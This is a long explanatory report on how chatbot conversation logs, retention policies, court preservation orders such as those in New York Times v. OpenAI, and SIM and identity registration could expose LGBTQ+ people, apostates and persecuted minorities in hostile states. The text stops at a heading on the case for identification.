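# Surveillance and disclosure risks for at-risk users of AI systems in hostile states

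## People at risk, hostile states and what they could learn from AI use

Most AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on a company's computers rather than the user's own phone, so the company receives every question and usually keeps a copy for some time. The stored record, called the conversation log, contains the user's prompts, uploaded files and the system's replies. A leaked log would do little more than embarrass many people, but it could lead to arrest for those who have admitted, or come close to admitting, something their government punishes.

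An at-risk user is a person whom the state, or people it tolerates, may punish for their sexuality, gender identity, belief or ethnicity if an AI conversation is exposed. A hostile state is one that criminalizes or persecutes that user's group, so the same state may be safe for the user's neighbor.

The "people it tolerates" include families. Mubarak Bala, a Nigerian humanist, tells his own story in Humanists International's *The Freedom of Thought Report 2025* (2026). After he publicly renounced Islam in 2014, his father had him confined in a psychiatric ward. One doctor refused to take part, saying that atheism is not an illness, so his father found another. Bala got out after 18 days only because a strike emptied the hospital, and the police arrested him six years later.

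### Which states are hostile, and to whom

In June 2026, 65 UN member states still criminalised consensual same-sex acts, according to *Pride Month*, an update from ILGA World, a federation that tracks these laws. The total rose in 2025 after nearly ten years without an increase. Burkina Faso adopted its first such law and Trinidad and Tobago reversed a ruling that had lifted its ban, while Saint Lucia decriminalised same-sex acts. Seven member states prescribe the death penalty, and the legal position is uncertain in five more, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, an article on the same data. Human Dignity Trust's *Map of Jurisdictions that Criminalise LGBT People* lists 66 jurisdictions, not all of which are UN member states.

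A country's criminal code can overstate or understate the danger people face. Botswana did not formally remove its colonial-era provisions against same-sex acts until more than six years after its courts first struck them down. Russia has no law against same-sex acts as such, yet the state has declared the "LGBTI movement" an extremist organization, and ILGA World reports dozens of raids on clubs and charges of extremism against community members. Enforcement can also change quickly. When Senegal tightened its existing law, a wave of arrests and violence followed across the country.

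For belief, the relevant crimes are apostasy (leaving a religion) and blasphemy (insulting one). Humanists International lists nine countries where apostasy carries the death penalty in all or part of the country: Afghanistan, Brunei, Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Mauritania, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Pakistan has the death penalty for blasphemy but not for apostasy, and has prosecuted over a thousand people under its current blasphemy laws since 1988. Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026) reports that a person could go to prison for blasphemy in 65 countries and could be sentenced to death for either offense in 12. Pew Research Center found apostasy laws of any severity in 22 countries in 2019.

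Religious believers are also at risk, often in countries with no apostasy law. In 2026 the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body, recommended that the State Department designate 18 countries for "systematic, ongoing, and egregious violations" of religious freedom. HRWF's *2026 Annual Report of the United States Commission on International Religious Freedom* lists Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam among them, along with Iran and Saudi Arabia.

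China is also on the list, and it is the example for ethnicity. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, a finding the Chinese government rejects. Officials treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of extremism, although no Chinese statute makes it a crime to be Uyghur. A Uyghur user could therefore be harmed because of a question about prayer, even if it contains no admission.

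### Why at-risk people use chatbots

The most obvious reason at-risk people confide in AI systems is that they have nobody else to ask. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about using chatbots for their mental health. Both groups liked having immediate support and a safe place for intimate talk. The LGBTQ+ participants also used chatbots because they lacked support in real life. They asked how to cope with discrimination, and they rehearsed coming out and dating. Some of the advice was bad. A suggestion to come out to unsupportive parents could endanger a user who followed it, even if the chat log was never disclosed.

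The most recent evidence comes from Queer in AI, a community organization of researchers. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, of whom 60 were LGBTQ+ and 21 transgender, in August and September 2026 about 15 situations in mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The sample is small, and the 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true gap with 95 percent probability under the statistical model) runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, so it just includes no difference. The gap was clearest for relationship advice, where it was 10 points and the interval excludes zero.

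Although the LGBTQ+ respondents used chatbots less, 60 percent felt positive about them. Among transgender respondents, only a third did.

Respondents differed on what "private" means. One, still in the closet at the time, had asked a chatbot rather than a friend how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning. A lesbian in a rural, religious area said she would feel more comfortable with a chatbot than with someone who might be biased against her. Both wanted to keep a secret from the people around them, and a chatbot works well for that. Another respondent worried about the government. He would not mention his gender or orientation because he feared the chatbot might be connected to an effort to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff", but wrote that he tries "not [to] leave a record". Hobbs and colleagues point out that the users who value a chatbot as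 a way to avoid human scrutiny also stand to lose the most from an involuntary disclosure.

These findings do not carry over very far to hostile states. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only answers in English. Of the 73 respondents, 28 lived in the United States and another 28 in South Africa, the United Kingdom, Brazil or Portugal. None of these countries criminalizes same-sex acts, so at most 17 respondents could have lived in one that does. The people with most to fear are probably also the least likely to describe their sexuality to a survey platform that has their payment details. A gay man in Senegal has fewer alternatives to a chatbot than most of these respondents but more reason to avoid one, and the survey cannot show which matters more.

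*From Awareness to Practice*, a larger survey of 267 US chatbot users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, found that few paid much attention to privacy policies. LGBTQ+ users were more likely than others to share certain kinds of sensitive information, while heterosexual users tended to perceive higher risks. These findings differ slightly from the Queer in AI result but are compatible with it, since a group can use chatbots less often and still reveal more when it does. But both samples are of volunteers, so neither difference is strong evidence.

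Research on abortion perhaps offers the nearest parallel to life in a hostile state. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, a number of states banned it. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people from states with and without bans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The participants' worries included government surveillance and criminalization. Most still shared health information because they found the answers useful, but they were unwilling to share information about abortion and, in some cases, sexually transmitted infections or sexual orientation and gender identity. Few took precautions beyond saying less or deleting conversations, and many were unsure or mistaken about what the companies did with their data. The interviews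 document fear of prosecution but are not evidence that prosecutors have used such conversations.

Leanna Garfield of GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ organization, described the same pattern in the GO magazine article *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy*. She said that people ask chatbots about coming out and about HIV, and that most do not realize how long companies may keep the conversations. None of this work was designed to study apostates or persecuted ethnic minorities. Bala's account suggests that an unbeliever in a devout family would have much the same motive for asking a chatbot, but that is an inference.

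### One question and six points of exposure

Salma, a hypothetical user, lives in a country that punishes same-sex acts with prison. She wants to ask a chatbot whether her feelings for a friend mean she is a lesbian.

1. **Account.** She signs up with an email address and a phone number. If her mobile operator registered the number in her legal name, the account already leads to her.
2. **Network.** Her question travels over the operator's network. Encryption normally hides the words, but the operator can still see that her phone contacted a chatbot service, and when.
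3. **Server.** The provider's computers receive the question, produce an answer and store both, for a period that depends on the provider's rules and her settings.
4. **Reviewer.** Software may flag the exchange for a check, and an employee or contractor may then read it.
5. **Device.** The exchange also appears in the app on her phone. Her brother could read it there, and so could a police officer who made her unlock the phone.
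6. **Court.** Months later an investigator who has her name may demand the account's records from the provider, or a prosecutor may show a judge screenshots from the phone.

Every user of an ordinary cloud chatbot passes through the first three points. Most never reach the last, and they may never know whether a reviewer read anything. The order can also vary. For example, a brother who picks up the user's phone on the first evening needs no help from the provider, the operator or a court, and nothing the provider does on its own servers will stop him.

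### Four questions about any threat

In security engineering, a "threat model" describes which opponents a system has to withstand and what they can do. Four questions cover most of an at-risk user's threat model.

Whoever wants the data may be a security service looking for a user's whole circle of friends, a local officer hoping for a bribe, or a parent. In Bala's case, it was first his father and later the authorities of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria.

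A parent can pick up a user's phone, but the police can also detain the user. Two plain-clothes officers arrested Bala at his home in Kaduna state in April 2020 and transferred him to Kano, where the authorities held him for over a year without charge. However, a government that can jail any of its residents may have no means of compelling a provider with no office, staff or servers on its territory.

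Bala's case differs from Salma's because the court convicted him over social media posts, which anyone could read. Salma's question is not public, so the authorities would have to obtain it from her phone, the provider or somebody who had seen it. Even a very powerful state cannot obtain a log that the provider never kept. It might still learn from the network that she uses the service, but that would reveal much less.

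Disclosure can harm a user beyond the penalty in the statute. Bala received 24 years, which an appeal cut to five. By then he had been through solitary confinement, and people around him had warned that if he fought the charges he would die and his family and friends would become targets. He now lives in Germany because Nigeria is not safe for him. Disclosure can also harm people who never used the chatbot. If Salma names her friend, the log incriminates both women, even though her friend never agreed to the risk.

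A threat exists only if each of these questions has an answer. A provider can hope to reduce the threat by keeping a smaller record and making itself harder to compel, but it cannot change what a father does with the information or how the authorities apply the penal code once they have it.

### Why a small probability can matter

People usually weigh a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that an at-risk user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of going to prison because of a chatbot conversation. Most people accept odds like that without thinking when the worst outcome is a stolen credit card number, because a bank can refund the money. But nobody can give back five years spent in prison, and there is no sensible number for the harm when the penalty is death or a mob attacks the user before the police arrive.

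A provider faces these odds across all its users. If a million of them were at risk, odds of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 people imprisoned every year. An individual may reasonably bet that she will not be one of them, but on these numbers it is practically certain that somebody will be. A single breach, or one order for a whole database, could also expose thousands of people at once who had each judged their own risk to be negligible.

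Giving up a chatbot can also be risky. One respondent to the survey by Hobbs and colleagues had been suicidal and said that a chatbot offered many ways to seek help, and several others could not afford a therapist. Asking a friend or a doctor instead can also expose people like these. Knowing that disclosure is unlikely is therefore not enough for Salma to decide whether to type her question. She would need to know roughly how unlikely it is, and none of the studies above estimates that.

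## What a conversation record contains and when it is deleted

If Salma does type her question, the provider will store more than the question and the answer. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the published terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and gives a fair list of what such a service collects. The record contains the conversation log (which can include voice recordings), the results of automatic safety checks, and whatever the system has put into its memory, a feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation into later ones. It also contains non-content data: her account identifiers, the IP address of her internet connection, her device, her rough location and the time of each message.

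The provider keeps these things in several places, and the delete button reaches only some of them.

### Where one message goes

Salma's question first goes into her chat history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays there until she deletes it, even if she archives it. When she deletes it, the chat disappears from her account immediately and she cannot recover it, even through customer support. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, and until then it still exists on a server.

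OpenAI makes two exceptions to deletion. It can keep a chat longer if security or legal obligations require it, and it does not delete a chat it has already de-identified and detached from the account. It sets no maximum period for either. A safety flag can trigger the first exception. OpenAI may keep deleted chats, even temporary ones, if it has banned the account for breaking its rules, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a reprinted Washington Post report.

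OpenAI (2025) said in a court brief that it compresses older chats before moving them into long-term storage, which leaves only a little metadata searchable, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions a given phrase, OpenAI said, it would have to decompress billions of logs. That might discourage a search for everybody who ever asked about homosexuality, although the publishers suing OpenAI dispute its account of what it can search. Compression does little to protect Salma once somebody has her account, because the service must be able to find her old chats to show them to her.

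OpenAI gives a separate backup period only for files in business workspaces, which may stay in backups for up to 30 more days after deletion. The 30-day limit presumably covers backups of ordinary chats.

If Salma uploads a screenshot of her friend's messages, ChatGPT may save it in a separate library, where it remains even if she deletes the chat. If she adds a file to a project (a folder of related chats and documents), it remains until she deletes the file or the project.

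Unless she opts out, the provider may also use the chat to train future models. Christakis found that at least two of the five providers let a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button override the opt-out for the whole conversation. Deleting the chat later cannot undo its influence on the parameters of a model already trained on it.

OpenAI puts ChatGPT's memory controls under "Personalization", separate from the data controls, so a user who deletes a revealing chat should check there too. A temporary chat creates no memories and doesn't appear in the chat history. It can still draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalization off at the start, so something she told ChatGPT last year could reappear in a chat she thought was separate.

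### What agents add to the log

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so it often needs access to a user's mail, files or calendar, and what it reads can end up in the log. When ChatGPT uses data from a connected app such as Gmail or Google Drive in a conversation, OpenAI stores that data with the conversation. Disconnecting the app stops ChatGPT from reading more, but the user has to delete the conversation to remove the data already stored.

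Suppose Salma asks an agent to check her email for when her friend is free. The conversation log may then contain the friend's own words. If Salma deleted the email from her mailbox, any copy in the log would remain. Her friend would have no way of knowing about it.

An AI agent's record can include screenshots as well as chats. Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, took screenshots as it worked. All Global News' *OpenAI Data Retention Policy* (2025) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep those screenshots and the accompanying chats for up to 90 days after the user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's reason for the longer period was to prevent misuse, and a company has more abuse to investigate when its software can act on websites.

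### How the providers' terms compare

Most of the large providers offer something like OpenAI's arrangement, with varying exceptions. Christakis read documents the companies had published, which he collected in February 2026. He did not audit their systems, so he did not confirm that the companies keep to these periods. For Meta, which was not among his five providers, he cites a Stanford study that found that six American developers trained on chats by default.

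| Term | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | At one provider in Christakis's study, 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Anthropic: up to 30 days in most cases |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Anthropic: the same, under the name "incognito chats" |
| Training on consumer chats | On by default | On by default at Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek |
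| Chats flagged or reviewed for safety | Longer if security or legal obligations require it | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed and seven years for safety scores, depending on the provider |

The five-year period no longer applies if the user deletes the chat. The three-year period is worse for somebody like Salma because it continues even after she deletes the chat, and she would probably never learn that anyone had reviewed it.

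Christakis found an interface warning about human review in only one service, Gemini. The warning is not to enter anything you would not want a reviewer to see. This is sound advice, but at-risk users who follow it cannot ask most of what they want to ask.

Some business customers can buy "zero data retention", under which the provider stores neither prompts nor replies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell it to consumers. An ordinary work account does not give the same protection, because the employer manages it and may be able to read the chats.

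### A worked example

Suppose Salma sends 20 messages a day and deletes all her chats every Sunday night, and the provider purges them 30 days later. A message she sends just before deleting stays on the server for 30 days, and one she sends just after stays for 37, because she does not delete it until the following Sunday. At any moment, the server therefore holds her last 30 to 37 days of messages, or 600 to 740 messages, plus the replies. OpenAI promises to purge deleted chats *within* 30 days, so for ChatGPT these numbers are upper limits.

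Deleting more often barely changes this, because the provider's 30-day retention period accounts for nearly all of the total. If she cleared her history every night, the server would still hold 600 to 620 messages, and if she used only temporary chats, it could hold 600. If she never deleted anything, it would hold 7,300 after a year.

Frequent deletion does limit what someone can read by picking up a user's phone. Her brother could scroll through up to a week of messages if she deletes them weekly, but at most a day of them if she deletes them every night.

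With Operator's 90 days, the same weekly habit would have left 1,800 to 1,940 messages on the server, along with the screenshots.

### What a preservation request freezes

All of this assumes that nobody has told the provider to stop deleting data. Under US law, an agency can send a preservation request, which is a demand that a provider keep existing data while the agency seeks an order to disclose it. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to keeping the data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency makes a valid request for an extension. A preservation request does not let the agency read the data.

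If a request covering Salma's whole account arrived when the server held 700 of her messages, OpenAI would preserve those 700, presumably including any she had deleted but it had not yet purged. Her later messages would follow the normal deletion cycle unless the agency sent a new request. About five weeks later, the server would hold the 700 preserved messages and another 600 to 740 newer ones. If no order followed, OpenAI could purge the preserved messages after 90 days, or after 180 with the extension, when the oldest would be about seven months old.

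Salma might not be told if her data is preserved or disclosed. OpenAI normally notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. For preservation requests, it says only that it "may" notify them when circumstances warrant.

A preservation request covers only data that already exists, but a court can order a provider to keep all users' future data as well, with no end date. An order of this kind covered most ChatGPT users in 2025.

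### New York Times v. OpenAI: the order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. Chat logs are evidence in these cases because they can show whether ChatGPT reproduces the articles for its users. The publishers first asked in May 2024 for logs related to their content.

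In January 2025 Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. She asked whether the company could separate out the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had still not told her whether it would keep any of those chats without an order, and the publishers argued that the volume of deleted chats was significant.

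In an *Order* dated May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The duty applied "on a going forward basis" until she ruled otherwise, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In a second *Order* three days later, Wang (2025) denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. In June, OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented".

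The order mainly affected ordinary users. Writing for OpenAI, Lightcap (2025) explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most software developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI did not keep.

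OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. If Salma had kept to her routine, she would have sent 2,720 messages in that time. The server already held 600 to 740 of her messages when the order arrived, so OpenAI would have had 3,320 to 3,460 by the end, and she would have believed that she had deleted almost all of them.

OpenAI did not delete all the stored data when the order ended. In October 2025 it announced that the publishers were still demanding data from April to September, and that it would keep a "limited" amount of it. The data probably begins in April because of the 30-day delay before deleted chats are purged, so a chat that a user deleted in mid-April had not yet been purged on May 13.

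OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This exemption covered no state that criminalizes same-sex acts. If a gay man in Senegal deleted his chats in the summer of 2025, OpenAI may therefore still have had copies months later, when it no longer had copies of chats deleted by a man in France.

OpenAI held this data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. These restrictions are real, but they would not necessarily keep out a government, because a valid warrant also creates a legal obligation. The published record of the case shows no sign that any government has asked for this data. The risk is that copies still existed after users had deleted their conversations, which was the only step available to them.

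### The 20 million conversations, and 88 million more

The publishers demanded to read a different set of chats. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. They selected the conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI had given them. The sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business, education and developer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Most or all of these were therefore chats that OpenAI would have kept anyway, not the deleted ones that Wang's order had saved.

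The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers should see. OpenAI offered to search it for text that matched the publishers' works and hand over the results, but the publishers wanted the whole sample. They had earlier estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations had a specific connection to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample.

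Wang sided with the publishers in an *Order* dated November 7, 2025 and entered on the docket three days later, and she confirmed the decision on December 3. She included the unrelated chats because OpenAI's defense depends partly on them. The company argues that its use of the articles is lawful "fair use", in part because people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news. Chats about other subjects are evidence for or against this claim. The judge's point is reasonable, although OpenAI had suggested testing the claim with statistics about the topics of chats, without handing over their text.

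OpenAI appealed to Stein on two main grounds. It cited a 2010 ruling in which a federal appeals court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to the relevant ones. It also pointed out that Wang had allowed the Times to withhold its own staff's AI chat logs, which the newspaper had defended as private.

Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. He reasoned that ChatGPT users have a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because they disclose their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The law firm Pearl Cohen reports that he also relied on safeguards, namely the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order that limits who may see the material. Many at-risk users ask a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask, but by Stein's reasoning their disclosure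 is still voluntary and their privacy interest is still weaker.

OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that is not directly relevant. Other providers have faced similar demands. Anthropic agreed to hand over a sample of five million records in a suit by music publishers. Wang cited that case against OpenAI.

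On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a second batch of 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million. The new logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and "recently discovered". A company can discover 88 million conversations two years into a lawsuit, so outsiders should be careful about assuming that they know where all the copies are.

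The two sides now dispute how OpenAI handled the evidence. The publishers allege in the New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed on July 9, that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI replied on August 14, denying that it had violated a preservation order or misrepresented what it could search. In early November the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

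The publishers want these logs to prove copying, and nothing in the filings suggests they are interested in who the users are. The case matters to at-risk users mostly as a precedent. A private company in a commercial dispute got deletion suspended for most of ChatGPT's users and then obtained millions of their conversations.

### What de-identification removes

Both judges relied on OpenAI's de-identification process, which removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. OpenAI says the process is not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as a medical condition or an immigration problem.

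Suppose Salma had written that she teaches chemistry at the only girls' school in her town and thinks she is in love with Nour, who runs the pharmacy across the road. The process should remove Nour's name but could easily leave the rest. Anyone from the town would immediately recognize both women from those details, even though a stranger in New York would learn nothing useful from them.

The standard example of this problem dates from August 2006, when the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI used the story against the Times in its brief. OpenAI had a motive to stress the weakness of de-identification, since it was trying to avoid handing over the logs, and it did not name any ChatGPT user who had been identified this way.

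The publishers, by contrast, allege that OpenAI redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they became "unusable". Both sides could be right, because a crude filter might delete every name in a news article that ChatGPT had quoted and still leave a user's life story readable.

De-identification also means that Salma can no longer delete a chat once OpenAI has detached it from her account. Neither judge's reasoning depended on this drawback for the user.

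## How accounts are tied to real people

As long as a chat stays in Salma's account, an investigator doesn't have to work out who she is from what she wrote. The account may not contain her name, but it contains other information that leads to it, most simply her phone number. The provider has a record of the number, her mobile operator has a record of the identity card it checked when it sold the SIM card for that number, and the state has a record of where the holder of that identity card lives. An investigator who can get all three records can find her.

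| Link | What the provider may hold | Who can turn it into a name |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The number she signed up with | The mobile operator, from its SIM register |
| Payment card | Her name, billing address and the card's last digits, sometimes through a payment company | The bank that issued the card |
| Single sign-on (logging in through Google, Apple or a similar account) | An email address, often a name, and a fixed identifier | Google or Apple, from its own account records |
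| IP address | The address and time of each connection | The internet or mobile operator, from its connection logs |
| Device identifier | A code stored by the app or browser, and the phone model | Anyone who has the phone and can match the code |

Phone operators and banks are usually local companies, so a hostile state can order them to identify who holds a number or card. The AI provider is often abroad, in which case the state needs its help, or some other access to its records, to learn which number or card belongs to which account. A later section covers legal demands for such records.

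The state can also start with a known person and check whether she has an account. If the provider confirms Salma's number by texting her a code, her mobile operator can read the message, because ordinary text messages are not end-to-end encrypted. If she pays for a subscription with a local card, her bank sees the name of the company she paid. Both records show that she has an account, though not what she asked, and the state can get them without the provider's cooperation.

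IP addresses are less reliable. Mobile operators often put many customers behind one public address at the same time, so an operator can identify one of them only if it has kept its logs and knows the exact time and port number of the connection. A home connection leads to whoever signed the contract, who in Salma's case might be her father.

Mobile operators also record the IMEI, a serial number built into the handset. Ordinary apps on current phones generally cannot read it, so the AI provider is unlikely to have it. But if a user puts an anonymous SIM card into her old phone, the operator still sees the old serial number. Russia has started to register the link between SIM cards and handsets. Foreigners there must submit an IMEI and register their biometric data to get a mobile contract, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Disconnect Foreigners Who Have Not Submitted Biometric Data*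 (2025). A 2026 law links changes of SIM card to the IMEI more generally, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Tightening Control over Mobile Communications, russia Has Introduced “Children’s” Numbers* (2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its description of the law as a tool for "total surveillance" calls for some caution.

### SIM registration, and Uganda as an example

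About 160 governments require people to register prepaid SIM cards, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a position paper from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic decided against it. By 2021, 14 countries also required biometric data such as fingerprints, and Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Uganda among them.

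Uganda punishes same-sex acts with life imprisonment under a 2023 law. Mobile operators' duty to register SIM card users is older, and the Uganda Communications Commission's *Operational Guidelines on SIM Card Registration in Uganda* (2020) trace it to a 2010 law on intercepting communications.

At first, Ugandan mobile operators registered SIM cards using passports, village IDs and employment IDs, with no central system to check them against, so one person could appear under several identities, according to Pulse Uganda's *Why you shouldn't buy a SIM card from street vendors* (2025). In 2018 the regulator halted sales of new SIM cards for several weeks until operators had biometric card readers. The readers check each buyer against the national identity database in real time, according to Biometric Update's *SIM sales return to normal in Uganda*. The new rules also stopped people from buying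 a SIM card with somebody else's ID, as parents had often done for their children. A Ugandan phone number is therefore much better evidence of who somebody is than it was in 2010.

Governments usually justify SIM registration as a way to fight crime. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, says there is no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime, and that it can create a black market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards. GSMA is not neutral, because operators have to pay for registration, but it does acknowledge benefits such as easier access to mobile money. An at-risk user like Salma could buy a card registered to a stranger on the black market, but the police might then arrest the stranger.

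### China's real-name rules for AI services

It is unclear whether Chinese law requires chatbot providers to know their users' real names. The April 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI did require it, but the final version, in force since August 2023, dropped the clause. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a comparison of the two texts, finds only a duty to sign a service agreement with registered users. The final rules also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information.

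The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) that providers might still have to verify identities under the Cybersecurity Law. Article 26 of that law requires "true identity information" from users of internet access, phone service, instant messaging and services for publishing information, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version in force since January 2026. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

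China's rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for technology that generates text, images or sound, took effect in January 2023 and expressly cover question-and-answer dialogues. Article 9, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires providers to verify users' real identities, which they can do with a phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service.

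The same article first requires providers to verify users, and the law firm Latham & Watkins treats that duty as still binding in 2026. The article also forbids providers to offer unverified users "information publication services". A provider could argue that this ban leaves it free to answer an unverified user's questions in private, but the duty to verify is not limited to publication services.

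In China, a chatbot account registered with a phone number can be traced to a named person because the phone operator has already checked the customer's identity. Under the *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (DigiChina, 2013), the operator must inspect an identity document and record the customer's name, document number and address. The operator must keep these records for as long as the customer has the number and for two years afterwards. The police can therefore get the name from the operator, even if the chatbot company never sees an identity card.

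Suppose a Uyghur man asks a Chinese chatbot how to pray. The deep synthesis rules require the provider to review what users type, by software or by hand, and to record any "illegal or negative information" it finds and report it to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law requires the provider to assist the police and security agencies and to keep network logs for at least six months, though these logs need not include the text of his question. Whether a question about prayer counts as "illegal or negative" depends on how officials interpret the term, and in Xinjiang they would probably say it does.

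China has also built a state-run online identity service, which issues each user an identification number and a digital certificate. The final rules make its use voluntary, after a consultation that drew more than 17,000 suggestions, according to Caixin Global's *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification* (2025). In ARTICLE 19's *China* (2025), human rights groups had criticized the draft as a further restriction on free expression. Users who decline the service gain little anonymity, because their phone numbers are linked to the same identity cards.

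The newest rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, apply to AI companions, meaning services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or systems that answer factual questions. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text. Under Article 12, providers must require users to register and give necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 requires the provider to step in and promptly notify that guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm.

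Alerting a user's emergency contact could save lives, but it could also expose the user. A gay man might tell an AI companion that he wants to die because his family would reject him, when his emergency contact is his father. The rules require the provider to protect his privacy but don't specify how much it may tell his father. They also let him delete his chats and bar the provider from giving them to third parties without his consent, unless another law provides otherwise.

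### Identity and age checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Western providers have begun to collect identity documents too, although no general real-name law requires them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, but their checks leave different records.

OpenAI mainly wants to know whether a user is an adult. Its software estimates this from signals such as general conversation topics, times of use and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the estimate indicates that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a restricted version for teenagers. An adult can reverse this by giving the identity-verification company Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI never receives them, but it does receive a date of birth or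 an estimated age.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT and stuck there, some of whom said they would rather cancel than send a selfie to prove their age. They can usually keep using the restricted version without verifying, but OpenAI requires a check for some accounts, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that access may stay restricted until the user completes it.

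According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks users to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities, during routine "integrity checks", and for other safety or compliance reasons. The user must photograph an original passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry, which it compares with the document.

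Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them but doesn't specify the period in its explanation. It promises not to train models on this data or share it for marketing, but it may disclose the data in response to valid legal process.

Anthropic's check is more dangerous for Salma. A date of birth is a clue to her identity, but a passport gives her name. An investigator who obtained it could identify her without the mobile operator, even if she had signed up with an anonymous number.

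### The case for identification

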